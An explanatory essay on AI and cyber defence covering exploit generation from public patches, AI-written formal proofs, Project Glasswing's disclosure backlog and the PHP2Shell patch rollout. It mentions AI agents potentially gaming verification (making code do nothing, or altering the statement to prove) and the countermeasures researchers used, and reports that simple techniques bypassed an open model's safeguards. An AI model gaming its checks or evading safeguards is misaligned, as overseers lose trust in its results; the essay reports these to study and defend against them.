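If a hospital has fixed 99% of the 500 devices on its network, five are still open to attack, and an attacker may need only one. The attacker also needs nobody's agreement, while the hospital depends on its suppliers and has to keep treating patients. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot.

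Even a finished fix leaves people exposed until it reaches them, and attackers can use a published fix to skip the difficult work of finding the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and compromised six recent releases with about $1,000 of computation.

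The advantage is less clear once an attacker is inside. A long attack needs many steps to succeed, while a defender may need to notice only one. If each of 32 steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that they all work is

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19.

Ten independent attempts would raise the chance of at least one success to about 88%. AI makes repeated attempts cheap. AISI estimated that a very long run on one of its ranges cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the closed models it matched. But the 88% figure assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. AISI's earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-monitored network, the first failure might lead staff to block the next nine attempts.

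### Limits on attackers

Blanco reports that, by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights became public, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence that criminals were not using the model, because someone who runs it privately leaves no records with a provider, and investigators may never learn which software helped in an attack.

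Practical constraints can also slow attackers. Criminal hacking is an industry in which some groups sell access to networks they have entered, and others move money or trade in tools. Saxe argues that no single task is the bottleneck for most of this industry. A gang with plenty of ways into hospitals may gain little from finding another, since it still has to negotiate a ransom and launder the money. But Saxe expects agents to help with many of these tasks at once, which could reduce the delay more than a better tool for finding flaws would.

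If these limits added six months to A, they would greatly help defenders who could finish their work within a year but hardly help those whose rollout took five years.

Developers of closed models can also obstruct attackers directly. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models that are best at building exploits. Anthropic also screens requests to its Fable 5 model with programs called classifiers, which block requests that would help attackers far more than defenders. Prohibited uses include ransomware and the sabotage of medical devices. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that all failed against the protected Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product, but AISI likewise found that safeguards hardly impeded its work with open models.

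Z.ai added screening and monitoring to GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report criticism that such measures are harder to enforce once people download a model, alter it or combine it with other tools. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay attackers mainly until a comparable open model appears.

Open models also help defenders. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Z.ai argues that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools instead of depending on the few companies that control closed models. That is a fair point about who can defend themselves, but attackers get the tools on the same day.

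Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable model was public. But attackers using GLM-5.3 could still exploit a flaw found in April if the fix had not reached users by the time Z.ai published the model's weights.

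## How fast can AI now prove real software correct?

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities the defenders in Project Glasswing missed. A proof shows that software has no remaining flaws of the kinds its specification covers. Until recently, proofs were practical for few projects because experts had to work out most of each proof themselves, and the production lag, P, was years long even for a small program.

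### What a proof cost before AI

The usual yardstick is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps programs out of each other's memory). It has about 8,700 lines of C and a machine-checked proof of full correctness (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026). The kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, *Pre-QED*, 2026). The proof has 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025).

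*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on which programs are worth verifying, uses seL4 to estimate the effort larger projects would take. Limited data from earlier work suggest that proof effort grows in proportion to the length of the proof, proof length with the square of the specification's length, and specification length roughly in proportion to the length of the code. A program ten times as long would therefore need about a hundred times as much work. One plausible reason is that each new part of a program can interact with every existing part, so the number of possible interactions grows with the square of the number of parts.

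If a project of L lines took E person-years to verify, a program of n lines would take

effort = E × (n/L)².

The essay rounds seL4 to 10,000 lines and 20 person-years. For a program of 100,000 lines, the estimate is

20 × (100,000/10,000)² = 2,000 person-years.

If AI made the work ten times as fast, 200 person-years would remain, which would take 40 people five years even if they divided the work perfectly. Linux has about 40 million lines. Even if the seL4 team could now repeat its proof in eight person-years, as it has estimated, the formula gives 128 million person-years for Linux.

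The square also weakens the effect of any speed-up. With a budget of B person-years and AI that makes the work s times as fast, the longest program a team could verify has

n = L × √(sB/E) lines.

The essay assumes that nobody would put more than 7,500 person-years into verifying a program, which is a 2008 estimate of the effort needed to write the Linux kernel. That would be enough to prove about 190,000 lines of code correct without AI, 610,000 if AI made the work ten times faster, and 1.9 million if it made the work a hundred times faster, so a hundredfold speed-up raises the limit only tenfold. SQLite, a database found in most smartphones, would be within reach at 156,000 lines, but the Chrome browser, with about 50 million, would not.

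This estimate rests on thin evidence, because its starting figure for effort comes from a single project. It also leaves out the work of writing the specification. The exponent matters as much as the speed of the AI. If effort grew in proportion to code size, verifying 100,000 lines would take 200 person-years without AI, the same as the quadratic formula gives with a tenfold speed-up.

### The forecast of a three- to tenfold speed-up

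The essay's author considered speed-ups of three to ten times most plausible over the next few years, unless somebody made a major effort to do better. The speed-up was roughly 100 times on one American mathematics contest, where the best models scored above 90% in about 100 seconds and people get three hours, but contest problems are short and clearly stated. Proving real software correct involves the same messy code that programmers work with, and studies of programmers had found anything from a 56% speed-up to the 19% slowdown that METR measured in early 2025.

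An experiment with older models fits this range. In a June presentation, Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker, reported that the computer scientist Ilya Sergey had formalised and verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for financial programs that run on blockchains. A borrow checker rejects programs that would misuse data in memory. Sergey, working with Claude, produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, against an estimated five to six months without AI, a speedup of four to five times. Claude handled routine cases and repaired broken proofs, while Sergey supplied the new ideas. Reasoning about calls between functions alone took two days. The speedup depends on the estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI, and METR's surveys showed how far off such estimates can be.

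AI can now translate a finished proof even faster. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how parallel coding agents moved CompCert, a verified C compiler, from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The original proof took six person-years. However, the agents had that proof to follow, and working out how to prove something is usually the hard part.

### From crash tests to proofs

In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem avoided much of the usual work by choosing specifications that programmers had, in effect, already written. Many open-source projects use fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs and checks for crashes. To fuzz a library (code that other programs call), its developers write a harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these tests for open-source projects.

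Anthropic and Theorem turned each fuzz test into the claim that the test would pass on every input. Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, independently describe the method.

The first step is to compile the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor with a fairly simple set of instructions. The compiler adds checks that crash the program when it makes a memory error, such as reading past the end of its data, because it might otherwise keep running. Software then combines the compiled program with Theorem's mathematical description of the processor and of Linux, and automatically generates the statement that the program never crashes. Claude then writes the proof in Rocq.

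If the program has a real bug, no proof exists, so Claude changes the library, the software generates a new statement for the changed program, and Claude tries to prove that. Claude could easily cheat by making the program do nothing, since such a program never crashes. The researchers therefore penalised changes to the code, gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged every change for audit.

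Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties in the compiled code of 123 libraries, covering 239 entry points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), citing the technical paper, reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed around 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction.

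Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which a fuzzer is unlikely to try. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data, an error attackers often use to take over a machine. Where Claude changed a library to complete a proof, the proof covers the changed version, and users of the old version still have the bug.

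### The limits of the crash proofs

Each proof guarantees that the program ends normally for every input below 64 megabytes, without memory errors or failed internal checks. The researchers could raise this limit by running the process again. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) rightly stresses that the guarantee covers only those entry points in a modelled environment, not everything the libraries can do.

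Lim and colleagues give a small example of what a proof about a test harness can miss. Their library has one function that opens a stream of data, one that reads part of it and one that closes it. The read function is supposed to stop at the end of the data, but it compares the request with the total size instead of with what remains. The harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read the total and the remainder are equal, so the check works, and a proof that the harness never crashes is correct. But if the stream holds 64 bytes and a program reads 40 of them, then asks for 40 more, only 24 remain. The function copies 40 anyway, including 16 bytes from beyond the end, which might hold someone's password.

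Reading a stream in pieces is normal, so the library has a serious bug despite its valid proof. Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which turns its input into any sequence of calls that the library's rules allow. A proof about that harness would cover every program that uses the library correctly. They used AI agents to work out the rules from code and documentation, checked the resulting harnesses by hand, and published them for 29 libraries. Proofs about these harnesses are harder because the agent has to reason about call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

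Some flaws never cause a crash, such as one that makes a pump deliver ten times the right dose. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with errors like this, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Automated tools rarely detect them because nothing visibly fails. Some harnesses also check other properties, such as whether decompressing a compressed file returns the original, and the proof then covers those properties too. OpenNET also reports that Claude proved the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, correct against its published standard, which is much closer to what the seL4 team did.

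The modelled computer is also simpler than the ones most people own. The proofs cover RISC-V programs that do one thing at a time and include all their library code. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledged that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM" (quoted in Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, and phones use ARM.

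Leip illustrates the difference with a routine that compares two pieces of text. In the simple RISC-V setting, the routine has 14 instructions and four jumps. The version a common Linux library uses on Leip's x86 processor has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, because its programmers tuned it for speed. Two security companies, Zellic and V12, started work on this problem in mid-September 2026. By 30 October they had a proof that covers an x86 program's run from when Linux starts it until it exits. The proof assumes one particular processor and allows the program to crash during start-up, and the model covers only programs that do one thing at a time. Even so, they got past an important limit of the Anthropic work in about six weeks.

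Programs that do several things at once may take longer to prove correct. The version of seL4 for processors with several cores remains unverified, according to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes similar trouble in the standard library of Rust, a programming language designed to prevent memory errors. Nobody has solved the contest's challenges on data shared between threads, and the contest's automatic tool has to skip more than 9,600 functions that work with many types of data. This gap affects a lot of important software, including hospital servers, which handle many requests at once.

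### Signal's code down to the machine instructions

Google DeepMind sought a deeper guarantee for a single product, the encrypted messaging app Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) proves security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol, which is the set of rules by which two phones agree on keys and exchange messages. The proofs apply to libsignal's compiled code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instructions that phones use.

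In this system, an expert guides one agent as it writes the specification in Lean, and people approve the result. A separate team of agents then searches for proofs without guidance, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean verifies that it proves the approved statement. This prevents the proving agents from making their job easier by changing the statement, which an agent that controlled both the statement and the proof might do.

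Four of the properties are easy to state in terms of an attacker. Handshake secrecy means an eavesdropper can't learn the key that two people agree on when they first connect. Authentication means an attacker can't pose as one of them. If an attacker steals the current keys, forward secrecy protects earlier messages, and post-compromise security makes the conversation safe again once the phones exchange new keys. None of these properties follows from the absence of crashes, since a program could send every message unencrypted without ever crashing.

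The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to the paper. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower count of over three million, but the paper's figure is the better one to use. The proof rests on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but it is three times the length of seL4's code. A reviewer who could properly check 500 lines a day would need more than ten working weeks to check them all.

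*AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026) reports that the process took four weeks and that people had to review only about 1% of the codebase. Google DeepMind says that similar tasks used to take expert teams years. If that means two years, the process was about 26 times faster in calendar time, well above the essay's range of three to ten. But the four weeks probably exclude much of the work of building the agents and the processor model. Cryptographers had also studied Signal's protocol for years and proved properties of its design, so the agents did not have to discover why it is secure.

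Google DeepMind also tested whether the system would detect real flaws by putting two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed long before back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the agents proved that the copy was insecure. This is a useful check on the specification, because a badly written one might have let the flawed code pass. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both in advance.

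The proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out. They do not cover all of libsignal, let alone the app. Someone who breaks into a phone through its web browser can still read the messages on the screen.

Unlike many of the libraries in the Anthropic project, the libsignal code was unmodified. People already had it on their phones, so the proof required no rollout. The proof didn't immediately make any phone safer, but it gave people a better reason to trust the code and may save defenders from searching it for flaws. A proof about machine code covers one exact set of instructions, so the next version of libsignal will need its own.

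### Whether the quadratic estimate still holds

The proofs for 123 libraries in Anthropic's project do not directly disprove the estimate that verifying 100,000 lines would take 2,000 person-years. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification describes, whereas most of the Anthropic proofs show only that a program does not crash. The statement "this never crashes" stays the same length however long the program is. In the data behind the estimate, proof size grew with the square of specification size, a relationship that proofs with a fixed one-line goal barely test.

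If each of the 123 libraries had 10,000 lines and they were verified separately, as fully as seL4, the formula would give an estimate of 123 × 20, or 2,460 person-years. For a single program with the same 1.23 million lines, it would give 20 × 123², or about 300,000 person-years. Success with many libraries is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to verify one very large program, such as a browser.

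The estimate counts years of human effort, but agents now do most of that work. If proofs still grow with the square of the program's length, the longer proofs will raise computing costs. A program of 18,000 instructions needed 600,000 lines of proof. With that growth, a program a hundred times as long would need six billion lines, over thirty times the output of the whole Anthropic project. If proofs grow only in proportion to the code, it would need 60 million lines, which a large company can already afford. Lim and colleagues list the cost of generating proofs, and the reuse of proofs for code that several libraries share, among the problems still to solve.

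A good test would be a full proof of correctness for one program of 100,000 lines or more, with a record of the people and computation it took. SQLite and the file-transfer library libcurl, which runs in billions of devices, are the right size. If a small team and its agents proved one of them correct in a few months, there would be little reason to keep using the quadratic estimate for human effort.

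### Deciding what to prove

Once agents can write proofs quickly, people spend more of their time deciding what the proofs should establish. Lim and colleagues describe this as a shift "from how to prove to what to prove". Suppose a team needs two years to specify a program and twenty to prove it correct. If AI makes the proving a hundred times as fast, the total falls from 22 years to 2.2. Making the proving instant would save only another two or three months.

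Specifying a program is slow because the programmers often never settled what it should do. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove the queue correct, someone has to decide whether items must come out in the order they went in, what happens if the computer runs out of memory, and which operations must run without interruption. For old software, the people who knew the answers may have left. Much government and banking software is in COBOL, a language from 1959 with so many variants that a formal description in the 1990s covered only about 40% of the language.

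Tolmach and Klaus distinguish two ways a correct proof can mislead. In the first, the agent proves something about an inaccurate model of the program. Researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how Etcd, a database used in cloud systems, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook version of the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Such descriptions from the leading AI models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for matching the real code. Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided this problem by proving things about the machine code itself.

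In the second, the model is right but the statement does not mean what people intended. One AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5, or 45). The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Anything follows logically from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Similarly, if a proof about a pump assumed a combination of settings that can never occur, the checker would accept it, but the proof would guarantee nothing about any real patient.

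Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, Lean accepted 89.5% of an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, but only 60.5% were faithful to the originals. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty program specifications, so a second AI can't yet replace a careful reader. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification and gains if customers believe they need experts, but their figures come from other researchers. People make these mistakes too. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions a 2024 paper that found ten specification errors in real libraries, including an encryption library from Amazon.

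Some software comes with most of its specification already written. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project that starts from the published standards for encryption. People or agents translate each standard into Lean, and the researchers then compare the translation with the original, test it, and prove general properties it should have. Agents do the proofs about the code. This works well for encryption, compression and file formats, where a committee has already worked out the details, but nobody has published a comparable standard for software such as a hospital's booking system.

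The agents can also draft the specification, look for cases it omits, and show people examples of what it would allow. But someone still has to know whether a nurse should be able to override the pharmacy's limit in an emergency, and finding out may take several meetings with people unfamiliar with Lean.

Attackers can also target the code that a verified program depends on. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib and finding a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that Lean programs need to run. The proof of zlib did not cover the runtime. Proofs about machine code cover more because they include everything compiled into the program, though not the operating system beneath it.

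### Forecasts of automated verification

In December 2025, when coding assistants could write proofs with an expert's guidance, Martin Kleppmann predicted that verification would become mainstream (*Prediction*, 2025). He called proof writing one of the best uses for AI models and said he would prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code. He expected full automation within a few years, and he expected the difficulty to move to the specification, which still takes expertise to read and write.

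Within a year, agents in both the Anthropic and Google DeepMind projects were finding long proofs of fixed statements largely by themselves, so this part of the forecast came true. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) argues that AI has already made formal verification mainstream, citing a surge of new companies and interest from people who lead the development of popular coding tools. This evidence shows that the method has become fashionable among programmers, but not that hospitals and banks are running verified code. Keles is optimistic about the technology but isn't very reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people use the phrase for so many different guarantees.

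For a small program with a clear standard, P may now be a few weeks, and the essay's forecast of a three- to tenfold speed-up already looks too cautious. For a large program that does many things at once and that nobody has fully described, no comparable result exists to estimate P. The 29 harnesses that Lim and colleagues published are a convenient intermediate test, since they require more than the crash proofs but much less than a full description of a hospital's software.

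## How long does a fix take after AI finds a flaw?

Project Glasswing is the best-measured case so far of a defensive gain from AI that other people have to adopt. It involves ordinary patches, small corrections to existing code, which are easier to adopt than verified software. A maintainer applying a patch keeps the same program and tools, and may only have to review a few changed lines. With verified code, maintainers may also have to agree on a specification and redo proofs for each new version. If patches take a long time to reach users, verified replacements will probably take longer, though a program with a good proof should need fewer patches afterwards.

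### The partners and what they found

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Mythos Preview. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic promised $100 million worth of model use and $4 million for groups that support open-source software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports about 50 partners by 22 May. A second wave added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries and extended the project to the power, water and healthcare sectors.

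Within a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. The flaws the model found included a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in the video library FFmpeg. More than five million automated tests had missed the FFmpeg flaw.

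Anthropic's May update doesn't give the total number of these flaws that the partners had fixed. Anthropic kept a better record of a parallel effort, in which it scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published running totals on a dashboard.

### From candidate to installed patch

Claude first reads a project's code and lists candidates, places where it suspects a flaw. Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidates by 2 November. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real.

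Anthropic sends the reports to maintainers privately, so they can write a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. It had sent 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Outside firms had confirmed 1,862 of the findings and had not reviewed the other 3,225, in some cases because the maintainers wanted them straight away. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports and released fixes for 629.

The dashboard has no figure for installation. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be on many of the machines that need it.

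Much of the delay occurs before any maintainer is involved. The outside firms had reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic and the firms had not reported roughly 4,100 of the confirmed flaws to maintainers. Other people had already reported some of those, but Anthropic says many are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. Paying for more reviewers could fix this part of the problem, but the reports would then arrive faster at projects that already can't keep up with them.

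### Reports and patches from May to November

Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, posted the first figures from Anthropic's dashboard to a security mailing list the day after they appeared, which makes it possible to compare the figures on two dates. In the post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), he also pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means reported to maintainers, not made public.

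| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of these, sent without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports with a patch doubled, but the number without one tripled. In the 164 days between the two dates, Anthropic reported 3,491 more flaws and maintainers patched 532, which comes to about 149 reports and 22.7 patches a week. If Anthropic had stopped reporting on 2 November and maintainers had carried on at the same pace, clearing the backlog would have taken

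4,458 / 22.7 ≈ 196 weeks,

or nearly four years. This isn't a forecast, since maintainers may get faster and some of the reports will never need a fix. But by November anyone had been able to download GLM-5.3 for about two months, so the adaptation buffer for building exploits had run out with most of the reported flaws still open.

### What the totals leave out

Many of the reports were recent, so it would be wrong to conclude that maintainers ignore 88% of the reports they receive. The software industry conventionally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing a flaw, and a report from October had used only a few weeks of that.

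The 1,596 reports from before 22 May are a fairer test, because maintainers had at least 164 days to deal with them. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them, leaving 967 with no known patch. The true share is almost certainly lower, because some of the patches will have gone to later reports.

Anthropic also misses some patches. Maintainers often fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, and Anthropic then has to search the project's code with Claude to find the fix. If it had missed as many patches as it found, the share patched in November would be 25%.

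Some of the unreviewed reports, which make up 63% of the total, are false alarms. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, received five findings from Mythos Preview. Three were false, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Even if only one in five of the unreviewed reports were real, a harsh assumption to draw from five reports, there would be about 2,500 real flaws among the 5,087 reports. The 629 patches would cover a quarter of them.

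### The critics

The curl example comes from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a review of Anthropic's data nearly five months into the project. Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. He found that the dashboard listed 421 patches, but Anthropic's ledger, a list of the individual findings, showed only 202 findings as fixed. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, which led Garrity to question its claim that over 91% of reviewed findings were real.

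Delay may explain some of the mismatch, because Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice and withholds details of a finding until its disclosure window closes. The withdrawals are harder to attribute to delay, though a finding can be withdrawn for reasons other than being false.

Garrity also found that Claude had overrated the danger. Of the findings both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious classes, while maintainers put only 51.3% there. The outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of the 1,868 cases on the November dashboard. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply rules specific to their project that Claude can't see. For example, a maintainer may know that no attacker can reach the faulty code. Maintainers' ratings are therefore probably the better guide to urgency, and some of the backlog may be safe to fix later.

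In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called it weird that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. He found "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, since the details would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so when it later releases the finding, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the details haven't changed. The fingerprint can't confirm that a flaw is serious or that Anthropic's totals are right. The number of patches is small, as Schneier complains, because the people who write them are short of time.

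### Maintainers' time

Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly to give them time to design patches. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That figure probably understates the time a typical flaw takes, because it dates from May, when the slowest fixes can't have been finished.

Writing the corrected code is often the quick part of a fix. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, a maintainer has to understand the cause, find a fix that doesn't break something else, test it on different systems, agree on a publication date and warn the people who use the code. Many maintainers are volunteers who do this in the evenings after work.

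Maintainers also have to separate Anthropic's reports from many worse ones. The curl project closed its public bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, after AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The security team for PHP, a programming language used to build websites, published 15 vulnerabilities between the start of July and mid-October 2026. In the same period it worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, about seven for each vulnerability it published. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) explains that a team member reads every report and tries to reproduce it before the team gives a verdict.

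Waiting is also risky because other people can find the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Somebody else had found these flaws first and helped fix them, but a criminal could instead have found them and kept quiet.

### Organisations that fix their own code

Patching is much faster when the people who find a flaw also control the code. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. A release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

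Anthropic also sells a tool called Claude Security, which scans a company's code and proposes fixes. In the three weeks after its launch, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week. That is roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers patched the vulnerabilities Anthropic reported. The businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy and which is less capable than Mythos Preview, so access to the best model can't explain the difference. Anthropic says the businesses were faster because they were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

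The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not report how many flaws the customers found, how serious they were or how many companies took part. A large number of customers could produce 700 patches a week even if each one patched slowly. But the explanation is plausible, since a company's own programmers can approve a fix and install it on the company's servers the same day without having to persuade an outside maintainer.

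Mozilla controls Firefox's code but not its users' computers. Ament and colleagues' experiment showed how an attacker can exploit the time between a fix's publication and its delivery. A hospital is in a weaker position than Mozilla or the business customers because it usually can't change the software in its pumps.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run PHP. In October 2026 its developers released an emergency patch for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a web server. The working attacks came from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models, rather than from Glasswing. The case is useful because it is documented from the first hint of a problem to the servers that needed the fix.

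PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. If a request hit that limit at certain moments, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupted its memory. In one common set-up, an attacker could trigger this without logging in and before any of the website's own code ran.

A PHP developer noticed the first signs of the flaw in 2024, while fixing a problem that an outside audit had found. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why no fix followed. Each candidate fix would break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash servers, or require changes to many extensions written by other people. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on which drawback to accept. Nobody knew of a practical attack, and the few developers who understood this part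 of PHP had other work, so the effort stalled and restarted over many months, a delay the Foundation calls a "structural failure".

The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026, and on 11 August it reported a working attack with the same underlying cause. OpenAI independently reported that cause the same day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. Three organisations found the same flaw within two weeks, so a capable attacker might well have found it too.

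The fix then became the Foundation's top priority, with people working on it around the clock and through weekends. It was ready on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report and about two years after the first signs. AI had sped up the search for an attack, and the attack ended the argument about whether the problem was urgent, but the developers still had to choose which drawback to accept. The project was also short of staff, with one full-time employee alongside its contractors and volunteers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

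### Getting the PHP patch onto servers

The developers and their partners spent part of those 71 days getting the fix to the largest web hosting companies before its public release. This protected many websites at once, without their owners having to do anything. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, gives the early distribution much of the credit for preventing an initial wave of mass hacking.

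The flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online on 20 October, two days before the planned release. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon had already recorded an attempted attack on 17 October. Whittaker suggests that the attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) reports that many website owners took their sites offline until they could install the patch.

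InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators outside the big hosting companies who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the patched version and how to tell whether it had been installed.

Many PHP administrators found that there was no patch for their version. PHP's developers fixed versions 8.2 to 8.5 but, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*, released no fix for 8.1 or older. Cran (2026), in *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*, found that about three in four of the PHP services that reveal their version were running 8.1 or older. Their owners had to find a fix elsewhere or move to a newer version of PHP, which can break a website written for the old one. The proportion of all PHP servers without a fix was probably lower, because some Linux distributors write their own patches for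 old versions and administrators who hide their version number may be more careful than average.

Outdated software is common even when updates are free. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* looked at publicly reachable sites built with WordPress, a popular publishing system that runs on PHP. More than 70% ran outdated versions of PHP, and only 14% had the latest WordPress patch.

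These counts show how many servers would be hard to update, but they don't measure how quickly the others were updated. Measuring that requires scanning the same servers repeatedly to record when each one moves from an affected version to a fixed one, and servers that hide their version are hard to classify. Nine days after the release, Whittaker wrote that millions of websites and servers were still unpatched and expected patching to continue for some time. This is a journalist's judgement rather than a measured rate, but it fits the number of servers on old versions.

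Some owners got temporary protection sooner. The security company CrowdSec sells a firewall that can block attack requests without any change to PHP. Its *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the firewall's rule was active 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix and blocked a first attempt 24 minutes later. Over five days the company saw attempts from 1,187 internet addresses but no mass exploitation, because no public attack yet worked reliably against PHP's default settings. But by 27 October, the American government's cybersecurity agency and outside researchers had confirmed that some attacks had succeeded, according to Jones's *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (2026).

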